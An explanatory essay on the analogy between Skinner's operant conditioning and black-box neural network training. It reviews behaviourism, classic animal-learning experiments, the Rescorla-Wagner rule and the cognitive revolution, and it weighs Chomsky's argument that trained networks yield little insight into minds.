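# The Skinner box analogy: behaviourism, the cognitive revolution, and whether black-box training can yield theories of mind

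## The Skinner box, behaviourism and the argument about trained machines

The Skinner box analogy compares the training of artificial neural networks to the conditioning of laboratory animals. A Skinner box is a small chamber that delivers food when the animal inside presses a lever or pecks at a disc. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner (1904–1990) built it to study how the consequences of behaviour change behaviour, without any theory of what goes on inside the animal. He belonged to behaviourism, a school that rose to prominence in American psychology in the early twentieth century and made behaviour, rather than consciousness, the subject of the science.

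Many psychologists and linguists later concluded that behaviourism had taught them how to shape what an organism does and very little about its mind. Critics of machine learning make the same complaint about neural networks. Engineers train a network by adjusting it until its outputs come out right, and they need no theory of the internal structure that produces those outputs. If this was a dead end for the study of minds once, the critics argue, it should be one again. A theory of mind, in this dispute, is a scientific account of how a mind produces its behaviour. (Elsewhere in psychology the phrase usually refers to a person's ability to guess what others think.)

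### Inside the chamber

*The Behavior of Organisms* (Skinner, 1938) describes a typical lever as a brass rod an eighth of an inch thick. Eight centimetres of it ran along one wall of the box, 8 to 10 cm above the floor. The rat had to lift its forelegs, put one or both on the lever and press with about 10 grams of force, which lowered the lever 1.5 cm and set off the food dispenser. The rest of the equipment was little more than a few relays and timers, which switched lights and buzzers on and off and could disconnect the lever from the dispenser. Skinner chose white rats partly because they were cheap, took up little room and tolerated long experiments. He never used the name "Skinner box" and thought that a rival, Clark Hull, was responsible for it.

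Modern chambers keep the original design. In *Agonism at mGluR2 receptors reduces dysfunctional checking on a rodent analogue*, a drug study, each box has two retractable levers with a receptacle for 45-milligram sucrose pellets between them. Presses on a lever produce food when the lamp above it is lit.

The lever suited Skinner because nothing in particular makes a rat press it. A knee jerks when a doctor taps it, and Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a signal that regularly preceded food. In both cases a stimulus draws out the response, whereas a rat in a new box presses the lever now and then anyway. Skinner called such behaviour, which the animal emits and whose consequences make it more or less frequent, an operant. A consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent is a reinforcement. When the food stops, the behaviour dwindles, which psychologists call extinction. If presses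 have produced food only while the signal light was on, the rat presses a good deal more when the light comes on, but the light does not force a press the way the doctor's tap forces a knee to jerk.

Skinner measured the rate of responding. Each press moved a pen one small step up a strip of moving paper, so the slope of the line showed the rate. The textbook chapter *Behaviorism* reproduces one such record. The rat first pressed the lever after five minutes, got its pellet, and did not press again for almost an hour. Its first four presses took about two hours. The line then turns sharply upwards, because the rat pressed about a hundred times in the next half hour. Its rate had risen from one press every thirty minutes to more than three a minute.

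In *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?*, Skinner (1950) explained why he preferred response rate to other measures. The rate changes smoothly as a single animal learns, over a range of about a thousand to one. The delay before a response does not change smoothly, and rats do not press harder and harder as they learn. In a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes from *Cumulative Record*, he compared using the curves to using a microscope or a telescope.

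Waiting for the right response works for lever pressing but hardly for more unusual behaviour. For that, Skinner used shaping by successive approximation, which starts from whatever the animal already does. To get a hungry pigeon to peck a marble, he first gave it food for moving near the marble, then only for looking down towards it, then only for moving its head towards it, and finally only for pecking it. This took a few minutes.

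Once an animal has learned a behaviour, the experimenter can stop rewarding every instance of it. The rule that decides which responses earn food is called a schedule of reinforcement. In *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (1957), an article for the magazine American Scientist, Skinner described the main schedules using pigeons that pecked a translucent disc. On a fixed-interval schedule, the first peck after a set time, such as ten minutes, brings food. The birds hardly peck at the start of each interval and speed up towards its end, so the record looks scalloped. If the interval varies at random around an average of three minutes, they peck at a steady pace. A fixed-ratio schedule gives food after a set number of pecks, 210 in one experiment and 900 in another, and produces fast pecking with a short rest after each meal. A variable-ratio schedule, the principle behind gambling machines,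 produces very high rates of activity for little reward. After long training at 900 pecks per feeding, one pigeon pecked 73,000 times in its first four and a half hours with the food disconnected.

Signals could switch a single bird from one of these pecking patterns to another. Skinner and his colleague Charles Ferster attached a different schedule to each colour of the disc, so the same pigeon pecked in scallops when the disc was red, in fast runs when it was green and slowly when it was yellow. In one experiment they got nine different performances from one bird by using nine patterns as signals.

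Skinner thought that results like these made some theories unnecessary. One account of extinction held that unrewarded responding builds up an inner inhibition, which finally suppresses the behaviour. In experiments he reported in 1950, Skinner trained pigeons on an irregular schedule, with gaps between feedings that averaged five minutes and sometimes exceeded twenty-one, and then stopped the food. One bird went on to peck more than 6,000 times with little change of pace. Inhibition seems to have been absent during those pecks, and if it was, it is a poor explanation of a decline over a few hundred pecks in some other experiment. Skinner looked for the explanation in the situation instead. The more closely extinction resembles the conditions of training, he argued, the longer the bird continues. This is behaviourism at its strongest, because careful control of outside conditions seriously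 weakened a guess about what happens inside the animal.

### Watson, Skinner, Hull and Tolman

Behaviourists disagreed about what they were leaving out and why. John B. Watson, who launched the movement, objected to the evidence psychologists relied on. Psychologists of his day asked trained observers to report their own sensations, and when someone failed to reproduce a finding, they usually concluded that his introspection needed more training. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, Watson (1913) proposed to drop introspection and all reference to consciousness, and to make the prediction and control of behaviour the goal. He wrote that in a finished psychology one could predict the response from the stimulus and the stimulus from the response. He did not need to deny that animals are conscious, because he thought the experiments would go on exactly as before whether or not one assumed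 it. The rule that psychology should use only publicly observable data is called methodological behaviourism.

Skinner's own philosophy, radical behaviourism, dates from the 1940s, according to *What John B. Watson Meant to B. F. Skinner*, a history of a 1979 symposium. The name misleads people, because radical behaviourism includes thoughts and feelings. *Do We Need the Environment to Explain Operant Behavior?* quotes Skinner as placing the question of what is inside the skin, and how we know about it, at the heart of his position. But he refused to treat thoughts and feelings as inner causes. He regarded a thought as more behaviour, to be explained by the person's history and surroundings like any other behaviour. If someone says that a rat presses the lever because it expects food, Skinner argued, they then have to explain the expectation, which is probably harder than explaining the pressing,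 and people tend to stop there. He raised the same objection to loose talk about the nervous system, though he accepted neurology as a science in its own right.

Skinner used "theory" in a fairly narrow sense, to mean an explanation of behaviour by events at some other level of observation, described in different terms. He did not object to a formal theory that would summarise the relations between behaviour and outside conditions in a few terms, though he thought it too early to write one. The common summary that he was against theory is therefore too strong, though he did oppose the kind of theory that cognitive psychologists later wanted.

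Hull and Edward Tolman, the best known of the neobehaviourists, put variables between the stimulus and the response. Hull, who according to *Place vs. Response Learning* described his position as "a kind of neo-behaviorism", wanted quantitative laws from which he could deduce behaviour. One version of his formula, which the chapter *Behaviorism* prints with a few more subscripts, runs:

E = H × D × V × K

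Here E is the readiness to make a given response to a given stimulus, H is the strength of the habit built up by earlier training, D is drive (hours without food, for instance), V reflects the intensity of the stimulus and K is the appeal of the reward. Because the terms multiply, a drive near zero brings the whole product near zero, so a well-trained rat that has just eaten its fill should do next to nothing. The formula never predicted behaviour in any general way, but it encouraged other psychologists to write mathematical models. *Problems of Teaching the Behaviorist Perspective in the Cognitive Revolution*, a defence of the neobehaviourists, lists some of Hull's titles, among them "Knowledge and purpose as habit mechanisms" and "Mind, mechanism, and adaptive behavior", which suggest that he did not rule out studying the mind.

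In 1932 Tolman used the words "purpose" and "cognition" only for observable features of behaviour, such as a rat coming to choose the shorter of two paths to food. By 1948 he held that rats build an internal map of a maze and use it to find their way.

Behaviourists therefore differed in whether they treated the organism as a black box, known only by what goes in and what comes out. Watson did so as a rule of evidence. Hull and Tolman filled the box with quantities they inferred from outside it. Skinner left the box shut, but he objected to thinking in terms of input and output. In the preface he added to his 1938 book in 1966, he complained that this habit had led Tolman and Hull to invent inner processes, since output seldom follows from input in any simple way. He instead added more external factors to the account, including the reinforcer, the hours of deprivation and the history of training.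 With these included, he saw "no need to appeal to an inner apparatus". He thought an explanation of behaviour could do without the contents of the box, which is a bolder claim than Watson's.

### How engineers train a network

An artificial neural network is a computer program made up of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit combines the numbers it receives, giving more weight to some than to others, and passes on the result. A picture or a sentence goes in as a long string of numbers, and another string comes out. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the output is useless. The weights are the part that training changes, a very little at a time.

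One method uses labelled examples. Suppose a photograph is labelled "cat" and the network gives "cat" a probability of 20 per cent. The training program calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would raise that probability, adjusts the weights accordingly, and moves on to the next photograph. After many such steps, the network can often label photographs that were not in the training set.

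Next-token prediction applies the same procedure to text, and nobody has to write the labels. A token is a word or a piece of one. The network receives "The rat pressed the", and the right answer is whatever word came next in the original text. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, begin their training this way.

Reinforcement learning trains a system with a score instead of right answers. The system tries something, such as a move in a game or a reply to a question, and receives a number as its reward. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This clearly resembles the lever and the pellet, and Harvard's *Pivotal role of reinforcement learning in modern large language models* introduces the method with a rat that learns to press a lever when a light comes on. Developers also apply reinforcement learning to language models,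 commonly after a long period of next-token prediction.

In every case people choose the layout of the units, the data and the scoring. They do not write down the steps by which the finished network recognises a cat, and they can obtain a good network without learning what those steps are. "Black-box training" refers to this way of building a network. An engineer with access to the network can still read every one of its weights, whereas Skinner had no such access to the inside of a rat.

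### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr offered a useful way to describe what a theory of a system's inner workings would contain. As Katz (2012) explains in *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*, Marr held that one can understand a complex biological system at three levels: what it computes, the procedure it uses, and the hardware that runs the procedure. For example, two children who add 27 and 15 and both write 42 have computed the same thing. But they have used different procedures if one adds the units, carries a ten and adds the tens, while the other counts on from 27 in ones. A pocket calculator also gets 42, using yet another procedure and transistors instead of neurons. For sight, the subject of Marr's book *Vision*, the task is to get from an image on the retina to the objects in view, and the procedure is much harder to find.

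On this scheme, engineers who have just trained a network know the hardware and can usually state the task. They also know the training procedure, since they programmed it. But that procedure is different from the one the finished network uses to do the task, just as a teacher's lesson plan is different from the child's way of adding. Similarly, an experimenter can learn a good deal from a curve of lever presses about when the rat will press, but not how it uses the light and its memory of past pellets to arrive at a press.

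### The argument

The linguist Noam Chomsky, whose 1959 review of Skinner's book on language many people treat as the turning point against behaviourism, is the best-known source of the comparison. At a symposium at MIT in 2011, Katz reports, he objected that AI had adopted something like behaviourism in a computationally more sophisticated form. Set out in full, an argument of this kind has four premises:

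1. Behaviourism did without a theory of the organism's internal structure.
2. Behaviourism failed as a science of mind for that reason.
3. The black-box training of networks also does without a theory of internal structure.
4. A practice that does without such a theory yields little insight into intelligence.

The conclusion that black-box training yields little insight into intelligence follows from two premises, that networks come out of a practice without a theory and that such practices yield little insight. Behaviourism serves only as evidence for the second premise, and it is a single case, so the history of psychology contributes less to the argument than one might expect. A critic of black-box training could defend that premise without the history, but would then have to say what explanation requires and why a well-trained system cannot supply it.

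The history is also open to dispute. Hull and Tolman did have theories of inner variables, so the charge fits Skinner far better than behaviourism as a whole. And even if Skinner's programme failed as a science of mind, the lack of an inner theory may not be the reason. Perhaps lever presses and key pecks were too small a sample of behaviour, or perhaps animals and people don't learn most of what they know through reinforcement. For neural networks, much depends on whether the practice includes studying the trained network as well as training it. Engineers may learn little about intelligence from training alone, but the resulting network may be worth studying in a way that a conditioned pigeon was not.

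Conditioning plainly changes behaviour, and the four premises don't imply otherwise. During the Second World War Skinner worked on a scheme to steer missiles with pigeons trained to peck at a visual target. The chapter *Behaviorism* puts YouTube's recommendation system in the same tradition. The company recorded what people watched and used machine learning to predict which videos would keep them watching. By 2017 its users were watching a billion hours of video a day, ten times as much as in 2012, and the company had no theory of how their minds worked. In 1913 Watson had asked only for prediction and control. The critics hold trained machines to a different standard, explanation, so Chomsky can grant that a statistical system makes a useful search engine without giving up any part of his objection.

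## Animal experiments that reward alone did not explain

The claim that behaviourism failed because it lacked an inner theory rests partly on experiments by psychologists trained in the behaviourist tradition. From the late 1920s onwards, they repeatedly found animals behaving in ways that did not follow from what the experimenters had rewarded. Behaviourists replied to most of these results, and some of the replies were good.

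### Rats in a maze without food

Many early theories of learning descend from Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that a response becomes connected to a situation when something satisfying follows. Thorndike, an American psychologist, based the law largely on cats escaping from puzzle boxes. *The Effect of Unrewarded Exploration Upon Maze Learning in Rats* (Croake, 1963) explains that Hull modified the law by requiring the reinforcing event to reduce a drive such as hunger. On either view, a hungry rat that wanders through a maze and finds no food should learn nothing about the route.

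In 1929 Hugh Blodgett tested whether hungry rats could learn a maze without a reward. One group found food in the goal box at the end of the maze from the start, and learned the route at the usual pace. Another group found the box empty, and on the seventh day these rats were still entering almost as many blind alleys as on the first. After Blodgett put food in the box, they almost immediately made as few errors as the rats that had found food all along.

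Tolman and Charles Honzik published a longer version in 1930, with three groups of hungry rats. One group always found food, one never did, and one found none until day 11. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* plots their running times over 22 days. Ormrod (2008) points out that once the food appeared, the late-rewarded rats caught up with the always-rewarded ones and then overtook them. If they had only begun to learn on day 11, they should have needed about as many fed runs as the first group. It seems they already knew the maze but had had no reason to hurry. Psychologists call this latent learning, which does not show in performance until the animal has a use for it.

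Hull's side could answer that the mazes contained rewards other than food. The unfed rats in the 1930 experiment improved somewhat before day 11, which suggests that something was reinforcing them. In 1951 Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl let hungry rats explore a copy of Blodgett's maze with no food or water in it, and the rats came to avoid the blind alleys. Croake reports in *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento* (1973) that MacCorquodale and Meehl attributed this to the relief of getting out of a dead end.

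Hull also changed his theory. According to Croake's review, he added the incentive term K, which represents the appeal of the reward, in response to findings like these. Because K multiplies habit strength, raising it can turn a small difference between two tendencies into a large one. For example, exploration might leave the habit of taking the correct alley at 6 and the habit of taking the blind one at 5. With an incentive of 1, the two tendencies differ by only 1 and the rat wavers. If food then raises the incentive to 10, they differ by 10, and errors drop suddenly although the rat has learned nothing new about the route.

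In *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, Philip Jensen (1957) tested what rats learn by exploring. He let them explore a maze without food for six hours over two days. When the maze had blind alleys, these rats later did better than rats that had spent the time in a smaller maze. The advantage disappeared when he closed off the blind alleys during exploration, and it was also absent in a layout without blind alleys. Jensen concluded that rats mostly learn to avoid blind alleys. His results count against the idea that the rats memorise the whole layout, though knowing the layout is less useful in a maze where many routes lead to the food.

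A 1949 experiment by Tolman and Henry Gleitman is harder to explain as avoidance of dead ends. Over nine days, their rats found food equally often in two different boxes, one at each end of a T-shaped maze. The experimenters then carried the boxes to another room, where they fed each rat in one box and shocked it in the other. Two hours later they put the boxes back and let the rats run. Of 25 rats, 22 turned away from the side with the shock box, although nobody had ever punished them for turning that way. Hull usually explained such cases by supposing that faint anticipatory reactions to the box occur at the junction and steer the rat. This may work, but a reaction to a box that the rat cannot yet see is close to an expectation.

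Some attempts to replicate Blodgett's experiment failed, possibly because the experimenters used dry pellets where he had used wet mash, which satisfies thirst as well as hunger. Croake nevertheless concluded in 1973 that latent learning is real when experimenters control carefully for hidden rewards. Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and found that they commonly overstate the case by treating the experiments as unequivocal proof that learning needs no reinforcement and saying that behavioural theories could not account for them. They also describe Skinner as a stimulus-response theorist who thought reinforcement necessary for learning, as does Croake's thesis. Jensen considers this another error. The experiments do show that an animal's performance can be a poor guide to how much it has learned.

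### Tolman's maps

Tolman thought that the rats had learned where things were. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* recounts that stimulus-response theorists compared learning to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. In 1948, Tolman proposed a "cognitive map" instead. This is an internal representation, a state inside a system that stands for something and is used to produce behaviour. He distinguished narrow maps, which contain little more than one path to the food and are useless if that path is closed, from broad maps, which let the rat find another way.

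Tolman's best-known evidence for broad maps came from a maze shaped like a sunburst. He and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a single roundabout path, then blocked it and offered eighteen new paths fanning out from the same area. About a third of the rats took the path that led almost straight to where the food had been, far more than took any other. The switchboard account does not predict this, since the rats had never run along that path. However, a lamp stood near the food during both training and testing, so the rats may have headed for the light. Several later studies failed to reproduce the shortcut, and *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* criticises psychology textbooks for leaving out this follow-up work. Some researchers argued in the 1990s that the idea of cognitive maps was no longer useful.

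I think the map idea would be in a weaker position today if it still depended on the sunburst maze.

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded from single cells in the rat hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and found some that fire mainly when the rat is in one place. Maze studies had shown that rats can learn either to go to a place or to make a particular turn, depending on the conditions, as *Place vs. Response Learning* explains.

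Scholars dispute whether Tolman had left behaviourism by then. Philosophers and psychologists often treat his 1948 article as an early work of cognitive psychology. Delmore argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that this reading distorts the article, and that Tolman was continuing an old quarrel among behaviourists. If Delmore is right, the maze experiments count against Hull's and Thorndike's theories of learning more than against behaviourism as such.

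### Pigs and raccoons that stopped cooperating

Keller and Marian Breland, who had worked with Skinner on the pigeon-guided missile, left the university to train animals commercially. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they report that they had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for zoos, shop displays and television. Conditioning usually worked, but some animals learned a task and then got steadily worse at it.

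Pigs, for example, learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five coins for each reward. At first they did this eagerly, but after some weeks or months they began to repeatedly drop the coins on the way, push them along with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough food for the day. The Brelands suspected that it wasn't hungry enough, but making it hungrier made the problem worse. A raccoon that had to put two coins in a box spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without letting go. About a fifth of the chickens trained to peck plastic capsules off a slide started dragging them into the cage and pounding them on the floor.

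In each case the new behaviour resembled the way the species gets its food. Pigs root, raccoons rub and wash their prey, and chickens hammer at seed pods and insects. The Brelands called this instinctive drift. A theory based on reward would predict the reverse, because the rooting and rubbing took more effort and delayed the food. The Brelands blamed this failure on three unstated behaviourist assumptions: that an animal arrives in the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that an animal can learn to connect any response with any stimulus about equally well.

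This was a failure by Watson's standard, since the Brelands could neither predict nor control what the pigs did. But they did not say how often such failures occurred across their 6,000 animals, and they granted that one of their examples, a chicken that "danced" while it waited for food, might fit Skinner's account of accidental reinforcement. In *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, published by Cattle Dog Publishing, Marian Breland recalled that their critics among behaviour analysts thought the couple were abandoning the field, and that Skinner at first thought so too.

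Skinner answered in a 1966 essay that behaviour is shaped by both the evolution of the species and the experience of the individual, and that the two can conflict. He could still place the causes of behaviour outside the animal, because natural selection also depends on past environments. But a trainer could not use this account to predict which tasks would go wrong. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) offered a more specific explanation, comparing the drift to Pavlov's conditioning. The coin regularly comes before food, so the pig begins to treat the coin as it would treat food, whatever the trainer is rewarding.

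### Taste, light and illness

In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling tested the assumption that animals can learn to associate any stimulus with any outcome. Their rats drank flavoured water from a spout, and each lick also set off a flash of light and a click. Some rats were then made ill with X-rays or a toxic salt, while others got an electric shock to the feet. Afterwards the experimenters offered the rats flavoured water without the light and click, and plain water with them. The rats that had been ill avoided the flavoured water but drank the "bright, noisy" water. The shocked rats did the opposite.

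Because the two groups had opposite preferences, Garcia and Koelling could rule out the simplest explanation, that one cue was more noticeable. If taste were the stronger cue in general, it should have been the stronger cue for shock as well. The rats' experience was compatible with blaming either cue, and which one they blamed depended on what followed. In machine learning, a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data is called an inductive bias.

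Other experiments by Garcia's group showed that rats avoid a taste even if the illness begins many minutes later, whereas most conditioning experiments used gaps of seconds. Several learning theorists were sceptical, and some suggested that the taste lingers in the mouth or returns when the rat is sick, which would make the actual gap shorter. That might explain learning over long delays, but not why the shocked rats learned so little about the taste.

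### Blocking and surprise

Psychologists had also begun to ask whether a reward strengthens a response automatically or works by giving the learner information. In a 1947 review, Postman describes an experiment by Hans Wallach and Mary Henle in which people guessed which number went with each word. They told the participants that the task tested extrasensory perception and that an answer called right on one trial might be wrong on the next. The participants then repeated rewarded answers no more often than punished ones. Postman thought the question was still open, partly because an experimenter can never be sure that a reward carries no information.

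Leon Kamin studied learned fear in rats in the late 1960s. While the rats pressed a lever for food, a three-minute signal occasionally came on and ended with a shock. A frightened rat presses less, so Kamin compared pressing during the signal with pressing just before it. On his scale, 0.5 means the signal made no difference and 0 means the rat stopped pressing.

One group had eight trials in which a light and a noise came on together before the shock. When Kamin later tested the light alone, these rats almost stopped pressing, with a score of 0.05. Another group first had sixteen trials in which the noise alone came before the shock, then the same eight trials. These rats scored 0.45 when tested with the light, so they were hardly afraid of it. The earlier training with the noise had blocked learning about the light. This difference contradicts the assumption that pairing a stimulus with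 a reinforcer is enough to connect them, because both groups had experienced the light and the shock together equally often. Kamin suggested that animals learn about an outcome only when it surprises them.

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into an equation. After each trial, the associative strength V of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is the maximum strength that the outcome can support, which is higher for a stronger shock and zero if nothing happens. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present, or how strongly the animal expects the outcome. The difference between them is the prediction error, the gap between the outcome the animal expected and the one it got. α and β set the speed of learning, with α depending on the cue and β on the outcome.

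For Kamin's experiment, let λ be 100 and let αβ be 0.2 for both the noise and the light. On the first trial with the noise alone, the rat expects nothing, so the noise gains 0.2 × (100 − 0) = 20. On the second it gains 0.2 × (100 − 20) = 16, reaching 36. The gains keep shrinking, and after sixteen trials the noise has reached 97.2. When the light is then added, the total expectation is 97.2 + 0, so the prediction error is only 2.8 and the light gains 0.2 × 2.8, or about 0.56. A rat without the earlier training starts with an error of 100, so the light gains 20 on the first trial.

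| Training before the light first appears | Prediction error on the first joint trial | Light's strength after eight joint trials |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 49.2 |
| Sixteen trials with the noise | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Sixteen trials with the noise, then a stronger shock (λ = 150) | 52.8 | 26.0 |

The last row corresponds to another of Kamin's findings, that the rats did learn to fear the light if he made the shock stronger when he added the light to the noise.

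This result depends on summing the strengths of the cues. Under earlier rules, which compared the outcome with each cue's strength separately (λ − V), the light would gain 20 on its first trial regardless of the noise and reach 83.2 after eight. The sum also predicts, less intuitively, that cues can lose strength even when the shock still follows. If a rat is trained with a tone and a light separately until each stands at 100, and then gets both together with the usual shock, it expects 200 but receives 100, so each cue loses 0.2 × 100 = 20 on the first trial. Rescorla had reported a loss of this kind in 1970.

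Blocking is less reliable than textbooks suggest. In 2016 Elisa Maes and colleagues reported fifteen experiments with rats and mice that failed to produce it, so it probably depends on conditions that nobody has fully identified. The equation has lasted nevertheless. Roediger (2004), in *What Happened to Behaviorism*, calls it the main theoretical model in the neurobiology of learning. Its extension to successive moments in time, temporal-difference learning, helped explain the activity of dopamine cells.

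### What the equation does not cover

The Rescorla-Wagner rule supports both sides of the argument about behaviourism. To explain blocking, it needs an expectation, which Watson would have kept out of psychology and Skinner thought unnecessary. But the expectation is just a sum of connection strengths that the animal adjusts after each trial, and Hull had already tied quantities of this sort precisely to observable events, as *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* notes. So blocking refutes the idea that pairing is sufficient for learning, but does little to undermine associationism, the view that learning consists in forming and adjusting links through experience.

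Garcia and Koelling's result is harder to fit to the equation, in which α depends only on the cue and β only on the outcome. If rats learn faster about taste than about light when they become ill, taste must have the higher α, so they should also learn faster about taste when the outcome is a shock. The theory can accommodate the result by using a separate learning speed for each pairing of cue and outcome, but researchers then have to measure those speeds for each species, and the equation does not explain why they differ.

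The rule partly explains instinctive drift. If the coin predicts food, the rule gives the coin a high associative strength, which fits Staddon and Simmelhag's explanation. But the rule cannot predict that a pig will root the coin along the ground and a raccoon will rub it, because it does not specify how an animal will respond to the coin.

The equation does worst with learning that involves no reward or punishment. An animal that has often heard a harmless tone is slower to learn later that the tone signals a shock. According to the equation, hearing the tone earlier should change nothing, because the animal expected nothing and nothing happened. The same applies to Blodgett's rats in the empty maze, where λ and the expectation are both 0, so the change is 0. Even if exploring were slightly rewarding, V would record only how strongly a cue predicts an outcome. Tolman and Gleitman's rats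 needed to know which turn led to which box, and a single strength for each cue cannot store that.

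## What the cognitive revolution replaced, and how far

By the time Rescorla and Wagner published their equation in 1972, many psychologists had moved to a different kind of theory, in which the mind takes in, stores and transforms information in a series of steps. Explaining a behaviour then means specifying those steps, so a running computer program can serve as a psychological theory.

### A program as a theory

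In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that a theory of problem solving should predict how someone will do on a given task, identify the processes the person uses, and explain how people acquire the skill. Their theory consisted of memories that hold symbols, elementary operations on those symbols, and rules for combining the operations into a program. Each operation had to be definite enough for some known machine to carry it out. They considered a behaviour explained when a program of this kind generated it.

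They compared a program to the differential equation that describes an electrical circuit, and did not claim that brains resemble computer circuits. They thought psychologists could have written such programs even if nobody had ever built a computer. The computer was useful because it computed exactly what the theory predicted. In Marr's terms, they were proposing a theory of the procedure and leaving the hardware to others.

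Their example was the Logic Theorist, a program that proves theorems in elementary logic. Suppose it has to prove "p implies p". It first looks for a similar theorem that it could turn into this one by substituting symbols, and finds none. Next it looks for something that implies "p implies p", but using the candidate it finds would require proving p, which is impossible because p can be any statement. Finally it tries to build a chain of implications. It has already stored that p implies "p or p", so it only needs to show that "p or p" implies p, and that is an axiom.

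Newell and colleagues gave the program the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's classic work on logic, to prove. It proved 38 of them, about half in less than a minute each. Newell and colleagues estimated that searching through every possible proof would have taken hundreds or thousands of years for theorems the program proved in minutes.

They were just as interested in which problems were hard for the program. It proved one theorem in about ten seconds with the earlier theorems in memory, but failed when those theorems were erased. When they restored one helpful theorem as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. Another theorem took 45 minutes with all the earlier ones available but only 15 with the axioms and one relevant theorem, because the extra material had led the program to try approaches that failed. People also benefit from hints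 and get stuck when earlier problems have led them to the wrong approach.

These resemblances are fairly loose. Newell and colleagues had written the program to prove theorems, without fitting it to human data, and they said that only a qualitative comparison was possible so far. They also knew the objection that two systems can do the same thing by different processes, and replied that nobody else had specified any mechanism for these tasks, apart from brute force. That was a fair answer in 1958, but it weakens each time someone writes a different program that does equally well.

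### Thinking aloud

Newell and Simon compared their next program, the General Problem Solver, more closely with human thinking. The program compares its current expression with the target expression, picks out a difference, and looks for a rule that reduces differences of that kind. If it can't apply the rule yet, it sets a goal of making the rule applicable. Newell and Simon gave the same kind of logic problem to students and asked them to talk while they worked. In 1961 they published part of one student's transcript alongside the program's printed steps. The student often mentioned the same goals and tried the same rules as the program. But at one point he said he should have applied a rule to only one side of the expression and went back to do so, and nothing in the program corresponded to this.

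A record of final answers would not have revealed this mismatch. Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the method as inferring the processes a person uses from what they say while solving a problem. Waterman and Newell were trying to automate it with a program that tracked what the subject knew from moment to moment.

Watson might have suspected that thinking aloud was introspection. Newell and colleagues answered that it is behaviour, just as circling an answer on a test is, and that it differs from asking people for theories about their own minds. What the psychologist infers from the words is a separate question. The data were therefore as public as lever presses, although the theory was about what happens inside the person.

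Critics who complain that nobody knows how a trained network reaches its answers are asking for roughly this kind of account. A trained network meets part of the 1958 standard, since it is a running program that produces the behaviour. But its builders did not choose its steps as a hypothesis about how people think, and they usually cannot list those steps in terms a psychologist could compare with a transcript.

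The hand-written programs had a gap of their own. Programmers had supplied the strategies, so the programs did not explain where strategies come from. The Logic Theorist had only a few ways of learning. Anderson (1993) argued that research on problem solving would have achieved more if it had drawn on learning theory, and that learning research had lost even more by leaving out problem solving. Ohlsson (2012) still regarded search through possible solutions as the core of what psychologists know about how people solve unfamiliar problems, but called the theory seriously incomplete, partly because it does not explain where people's search strategies come from. Skinner had made much the same objection to inner causes, that they were left unexplained themselves.

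### Miller's recollection

George Miller, one of the founders of cognitive psychology, described the change as a participant in *The cognitive revolution* (Miller, 2003). As a graduate student at Harvard in the early 1940s, he learned to translate his ideas into behaviourist terms, in which perception became "discrimination" and memory became "learning". He professed a behaviourist bias in the preface to a 1951 book on language, but by 1956 he had stopped pretending to be a behaviourist.

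In 1948 the neuropsychologist Karl Lashley had already argued that chains of stimulus and response could not explain the order of words in a sentence. But Miller dated the conception of cognitive science to 11 September 1956, the second day of a symposium on information theory at MIT. Newell and Simon presented their logic program. A group from IBM had used the largest computer then available to test a theory of how brain cells form working groups. Chomsky presented his new approach to grammar, and Miller talked about the limits of short-term memory. Miller left feeling, in a way "more intuitive than rational", that all of this work belonged together.

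In 1960 Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram published *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, which proposed a feedback loop in place of the reflex. Someone hammering a nail, for example, checks whether it is flush with the wood, hits it if not, and checks again. Ulric Neisser's *Cognitive Psychology* (1967) then gave the field its name and summarised its findings.

Funding also helped the cognitive revolution. A grant from the Carnegie Corporation supported the Center for Cognitive Studies, which Miller and Jerome Bruner founded at Harvard in 1960. When the Sloan Foundation was considering an investment in artificial intelligence in the late 1970s, Miller persuaded it, "shamelessly" by his own account, to fund a broader field.

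Miller's account also implies that the cognitive revolution overthrew behaviourism in only part of psychology. He stressed that the mind had never disappeared from social or clinical psychology, and that only experimentalists in the United States really believed behaviourism would work. Frederic Bartlett in Cambridge and Jean Piaget in Geneva had studied thinking all along.

### Doubts about the revolution

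Baars argued in *The Cognitive Revolution in Psychology* (1986) that a quiet revolution took place between 1955 and 1965. But even by his account, clinical psychologists were moving towards behaviourism while experimental psychologists were leaving it. Leahey (1992) called the revolutions of American psychology mythical and saw a good deal of continuity between cognitive psychology and methodological behaviourism. Cognitive psychologists did keep Watson's rule that evidence must be public.

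Greenwood argued in *Understanding the "cognitive revolution" in psychology* (1999) that the important change was in what theoretical terms meant. Behaviourists such as Hull had used intervening variables, which they defined by measurements. If "drive" just means hours without food, the term adds nothing to that measurement. Cognitive psychologists used hypothetical constructs, which are supposed to exist and to have properties beyond the measurements that first led psychologists to propose them. A memory store, for instance, might turn out to have a limited capacity. Greenwood traced this way of theorising back to the 1920s, so he did not think it began in the 1950s.

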